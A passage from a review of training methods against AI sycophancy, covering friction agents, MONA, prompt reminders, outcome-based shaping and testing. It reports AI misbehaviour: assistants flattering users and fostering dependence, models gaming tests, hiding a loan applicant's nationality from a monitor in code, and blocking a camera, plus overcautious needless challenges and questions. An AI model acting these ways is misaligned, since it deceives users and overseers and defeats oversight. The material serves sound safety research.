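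Real conversations contain too few such moments to train on, so the researchers generated them. GPT-4o played both an expert who proposed interventions and the group that received them. The simulated group scored each intervention from 1 to 10 for how much it helped the task, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Swapping in equivalent cards expanded the data for the puzzle to 68,618 pairs. The training method makes the preferred intervention more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. It compares the two with and without a written description of the disagreement, so that the model learns to recognise a disagreement as well as respond to one.

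The first paper relied on language-model judges to compare single interventions. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (first released as *Let's Roleplay*), let conversations run for ten turns after the agents joined, with GPT-4o-mini playing each member of the group. As in the first paper, they also used a second task, in which three people work out the weights of coloured blocks. These are some of the results:

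| How the researchers trained the agent | Groups' correct card choices | Shared beliefs, card task (share of possible) | Shared beliefs at the end, block task | Wrong shared beliefs, block task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction training | 48.5% | 20.1% | 5.1 | 7.1% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 20.9% | 5.7 | 16.6% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 18.0% | 3.8 | 7.0% |
| Copying expert conversations | 36.9% | 21.0% | 5.2 | 9.4% |

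Groups with the DPO agent agreed on slightly more than groups with the friction agent, but more of what they agreed on was wrong. A measure that counted only how much people agreed would have wrongly ranked the DPO agent higher.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper gives a standard error of about one percentage point for correct card choices, which is what 2,500 independent yes-or-no results would produce. With 50 conversations, it would be about seven points. The researchers probably counted each participant's answer at each turn as a separate result, although answers within a conversation depend on one another. The results also include no group without an agent, so they compare kinds of interruption but can't show that interrupting is better than silence.

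A second condition complicates the explanation. The researchers told the simulated groups to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. With the friction agent, correct choices still rose to 52.6 percent, and shared beliefs in the block task rose from 5.1 to 8.3. Nath and colleagues suggest that the groups converged on the agent's points by repeatedly restating them. But if the groups had strictly followed their instructions, a better intervention should have had little opportunity to help.

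The training signal is also closer to ordinary approval than the name suggests. The simulated people who receive an intervention rate it immediately, before anyone knows whether they will solve the puzzle. An intervention that sounds thoughtful could therefore score well without improving the solution. *Learning “Partner-Aware” Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* instead trains group members to make intelligent use of what an intervening partner tells them.

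### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

The assistant in the earlier example made the pasta seller dependent by discouraging her from seeing her accountant, which earned it little approval at first and much more later. Training that ignores later approval can't teach an assistant to do this, but it also gives the assistant no incentive to offer a useful correction that the user will appreciate only later.

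Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful planning without the manipulation. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

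The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The estimate can come from a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or even a research project if the case warrants one.

Here is how it might work on the pasta seller's three strategies, with the same invented approval scores for the first round as before:

| Action | Approval now | Overseer's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
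| Agree with the forecast | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct it | −0.5 | +2 | 1.5 |
| Discourage her from seeing her accountant | 0.2 | −2 | −1.8 |

The correction scores highest even though training optimizes only one step ahead. But if the overseer mistook the third action for healthy rapport and gave it +2, that action's total would be 2.2 and the assistant would learn to take it instead.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control present states and rewards, including the overseer's estimate, so it can gain by making a bad action sound wise. The choice of overseer therefore matters a great deal. If the pasta seller supplies the estimate herself, it becomes a foresight value, and the assistant can inflate it by misleading her.

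None of the experiments involved pleasing a user. They used three artificial settings in which an agent could cheat over several steps:

- A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass.
- A model summarised a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor looked for any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in code.
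- The designers wanted an agent in a simple grid world to score with one block, but it could obstruct a camera and then score twice.

MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings. In the programming task, its agent earned less training reward than the cheating agent but did better on independent, high-quality tests, so a developer who compared the two only by training reward would have chosen the cheating one.

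The researchers say that MONA can't stop a model from choosing a single answer because it matches the user's beliefs, as in everyday sycophancy. It might prevent a strategy that a model carries out over several visits, but nobody has tested this. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, since it may also stop a model from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

They found that cheating over several steps could return despite the short-sighted training when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes. Collecting ratings later could cause the same problem. If the pasta seller's rating after six weeks decides the reward for week one, the assistant again has a reason to influence her in between. An overseer could avoid this by relying on evidence the assistant had no part in producing, such as how long other companies' subscribers stay.

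### Reminding a model about the long run

The easiest way to get a model to consider a longer horizon is to ask it to. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

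Models played 30 rounds against computer opponents whose behaviour came from an earlier experiment with people. Generous opponents always returned cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. Extortionate ones were quicker to exploit a cooperative partner. Jung and colleagues measured sensitivity to the partner's strategy as

share of cooperative moves against generous opponents − share against extortionate ones

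In some games, the prompt included an added sentence stating that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. This raised the sensitivity of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, from 0.53 to 0.80. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, moved only from −0.12 to −0.10. The paper's main table compares the 0.80 with a baseline of 0.29, which exaggerates the effect because that baseline is an average over three reasoning models.

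Qwen's written reasoning suggests why the sentence helped. In some games, it estimated the chance p that its partner would cooperate, then compared 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting. Defecting always scores higher in that comparison because the calculation treats p as fixed, ignoring how defecting now affects the partner's later choices. The published settings imply that, against the most generous opponent, always defecting is ahead of always cooperating for three rounds and behind from the fourth. Over 30 rounds, it earns about 69 points on average, compared with 90 for always cooperating. The original prompt had already told the model to maximise its total score, so the reminder helped it act on an existing goal.

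However, a more sensitive model can get a worse long-run result. Against the strongest extortionist, the same settings give about 55 points for always cooperating and 30 for always defecting. A model that punishes extortion scores well on Jung and colleagues' measure but loses points. The reminder was about total payoff, though the model may have good reasons to punish an unfair partner.

The test covered one model of each type, and the opponents had no feelings or beliefs for an assistant to manipulate. The most relevant result for assistants is that the instruction-tuned models showed what the researchers call passive compliance. Llama tended to cooperate at least as much after a betrayal as after mutual cooperation. A line about the long run in a system prompt may have little effect on a model that behaves this way, and it would leave open whose long-run interests should count.

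### Learning from later results

Anderson and colleagues propose training directly on results, such as whether the user later regrets a decision, sees it more clearly or makes progress towards a goal. They describe three ways to do this, from least to most expensive.

The least demanding way to train and test for longer horizons is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. A reply might score well for inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or for offering sympathy without endorsing a claim. Researchers would still have to check that such replies lead to better results. The most demanding way is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that end in less regret, which means waiting for people to report back.

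A value model lies between these approaches. It predicts the eventual result from the conversation so far, which helps assign credit to individual replies. If the pasta seller reports after ten visits that she is glad of the advice, her report provides only one score to distribute over hundreds of replies. A value model can supply a score after every turn.

Anderson and colleagues suggest using these predictions through potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999. The bonus for a turn is

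γ × prediction after the turn − prediction before it

Suppose, for simplicity, that the discount factor γ is 1 and the value model predicts a 0.3 chance that the pasta seller will be glad of the advice. The assistant flatters her, and the prediction wrongly rises to 0.8, which earns a bonus of 0.5. When the series ends, the software sets the prediction to zero and counts the real result as a separate reward, so the last bonus is −0.8 and the total is −0.3. Any other sequence of replies would also produce bonuses totalling −0.3, so fooling the value model gains nothing overall. This holds only if training counts the whole series, because myopic training would reward the flattery with 0.5 and ignore the later −0.8.

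Shaping distributes a reward over time, but designers still have to choose the reward. If the final signal is the user's own report of regret, the assistant can still score well by leaving her content with a bad result, as in the example of Alice and her junk food. Anderson and colleagues propose using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside measures specific to the decision, which would make it harder for the assistant to score well by influencing a single answer. They have not trained a model this way.

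Follow-up also reduces users' privacy. To learn whether the pasta seller's customers stayed, a company has to ask her or look at her accounts. Anderson and colleagues want follow-up to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible, and they point out that companies already optimise for engagement without such scrutiny. But voluntary follow-up has its own bias, because people who lost their savings may be less willing to answer a survey from the assistant's maker.

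### How well simulated users match people

Most of these methods depend on a language model that plays the user. There is little evidence that it does so accurately, and most of that evidence concerns easy judgements. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers chose much as people did when the task was to find a television with a given feature. Nath and colleagues asked two undergraduates to choose the better of two interventions in 50 pairs from each task. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for the card puzzle and 0.58 for the blocks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two choices are equally common, these scores correspond to agreement on 96 and 79 percent of pairs. Nath and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's preferences match people's. Even if they do, choosing between two written interventions is different from reacting to one during an argument.

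*CollabLLM* allows a more direct comparison, because Wu and colleagues tried the same three assistants on simulated and real users. In the simulated article task, the version instructed to ask questions produced 12 percent less text per conversation than the original model, but real people took longer with it. The trained model saved them 10.4 percent of their time compared with the original and 15.6 percent compared with the instructed version, which implies that the instructed version was about 6 percent slower than the original. Text and minutes are different measures, and the writing tasks differed too. Still, one participant complained of getting "the same questions over and over", and a simulated user doesn't spend time answering or get bored.

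Simulated users may also be too easy to persuade. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, the chatbot changed its position much more than people did, and a simulated user is also a chatbot, with different instructions. If it gives way more readily than a person, training on its reactions will overstate what persuasion can achieve and may teach the assistant to try to persuade users. A simulated user could also be too hard to persuade, like Tang and colleagues', which was designed never to concede anything.

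A developer could test a simulator by giving the same advice to people and to simulated users, then comparing how much their beliefs, plans and ratings change over several visits. Matching people's average rating after one visit wouldn't be enough, because two users can give the same rating and react quite differently to the next correction.

### Testing before release

OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after withdrawing its GPT-4o update, but its announcement did not commit it to following the same users across conversations. Researchers' tests also mostly stop at the end of a conversation. Memory tests go a little further. Jain and colleagues, for example, gave models two weeks of a student's history and scored one new reply. Such a test can detect how past conversations have changed the assistant, but not how they have changed the student.

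Anderson and colleagues want developers to rerun the same scenarios after every major update to see whether the new version endorses or challenges people more. They would also compare how it treats different groups of users, since a model could become less sycophantic on average and still flatter some groups while correcting others. They think companies that advertise a well-being mode should publish what they trained it for and how they tested it.

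Testing on people over several weeks is feasible for common, moderate effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations on satisfaction with other people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two versions of a model, a developer would need about 390 people per version by the usual formula, which is a small trial for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Running the test for three weeks is probably the greater obstacle, because developers often update their models quickly.

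Detecting rare harms takes far more data. Sharma and colleagues found that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. To detect a 20 percent increase in that rate with the same reliability, a developer would need about 560,000 conversations with each version. Only real use produces ordinary conversations on that scale, so no laboratory trial can rule out such an increase before release. A company can release the new version to a small share of users first, compare the rates, and stop if they rise. This works only if the company counts signs of harm instead of relying on thumbs-ups.

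### When a correction goes too far

An assistant that has learned to challenge people may do so even when they are right. Wu and colleagues' model showed a similar problem with clarifying questions. They tested a version trained on coding with a set of general questions, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent.

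The paper gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, and the trained model scores higher on that average. Training adds 36.6 correct choices per 100 ambiguous questions but loses 18.1 per 100 clear ones, so in use the trained model makes the right choice more often only if at least about a third of questions are ambiguous.

Friction agents face the same problem. In the conversations Nath and colleagues started from, people made 3.46 probing remarks per group, or about one remark in ten. The researchers say that an ideal agent would not interrupt arbitrarily, but in their tests the agent intervened on every turn. The tests therefore measured how well the agent interrupts, but not how well it chooses when to stay silent. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* describes an approach in which one component decides whether to intervene and another writes the intervention.

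A test of disagreement should likewise include cases in which the user is right, like the pasta seller's bicycles, alongside cases in which she is wrong, like her forecast. A needless question about the bicycles wastes a minute, while endorsing the forecast could lead her to lose her savings, so a developer might accept many needless challenges to prevent one missed correction. The acceptable ratio would be different in a conversation about dinner.

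Needless challenges also do indirect harm, because people stop listening. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological research on reactance, the tendency to resist advice that feels like pressure. They note that users complained when assistants were too affirming, and again when the assistants became cold. If the assistant has already questioned the bicycles, the company's name and the colour of the boxes, the pasta seller will probably pay less attention when it questions the forecast.

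### What companies gain from engagement

A remedy also has to withstand commercial pressure at the company that adopts it. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation, even when the user would be better off talking less. They think redesigning the product isn't enough, because commercial optimisation would gradually erode any feature that works against what the model learned in training.

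They base this argument on incentives, whose effect they don't measure. The incentive also varies with how a company charges. If the pasta seller pays for each message, the company earns more from ten anxious visits than from one good answer. If she pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra message adds to the company's computing bill, and the company gains from it only if she renews. Like other measures of retention, a renewal doesn't show whether the advice helped.

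There is some evidence that agreement attracts users. People told Cheng and colleagues that they were more likely to return to an agreeable chatbot, and slightly more than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic assistant over two others. But Wu and colleagues' participants preferred an assistant that asked them questions, and they finished their work faster with it. They were using the assistant to help them write, so they could see the benefit within half an hour. Commercial pressure to agree is likely to do the most damage where users see the benefit of a correction late or never, as with a quarrel or a business forecast.

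Measuring results over a longer period can bring a company's interests closer to its users'. Facebook, for example, found that removing its clickbait filters eventually reduced activity. But the company has to be willing to lose some approval in the meantime, and OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts shows how hard that can be. Publishing sycophancy test results would help by giving customers a reason to prefer the assistant that does better on them.

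### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Signal | How far it looks ahead | What tests found | Can the assistant gain by influencing people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation (Liang and colleagues) | A rating given after a simulated outcome | Until the outcome appears, which took minutes in the human study | Better purchases and less regret among 200 shoppers | Less than with immediate ratings, but the rater still sees the conversation |
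| Simulated continuations (Wu and colleagues) | Task success, length and interactivity | One to three more turns | More satisfied writers who finished sooner, in one conversation | Hardly through task success, because the goal is fixed; possibly through interactivity |
| Friction agents (Nath and colleagues) | A simulated group's rating of each interruption | One turn in training, ten in testing | More correct card choices than other training methods, with no human participants | Yes, because the people it interrupts also rate it |
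| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | Immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate | As far as the overseer can foresee | No multi-step cheating in three artificial settings; no test of user approval | It gains nothing from influencing later ratings, but can gain by persuading the overseer now |
| A reminder in the prompt (Jung and colleagues) | None, since the model isn't retrained | A game of 30 rounds | A large change in one reasoning model and almost none in an instruction-tuned one | The reminder adds no reward for it, but doesn't remove habits from earlier training |
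| Later results (Anderson and colleagues) | Regret, clarity or progress at follow-up | Days, weeks or longer | Still a proposal | Yes, if the signal is the user's own later report |
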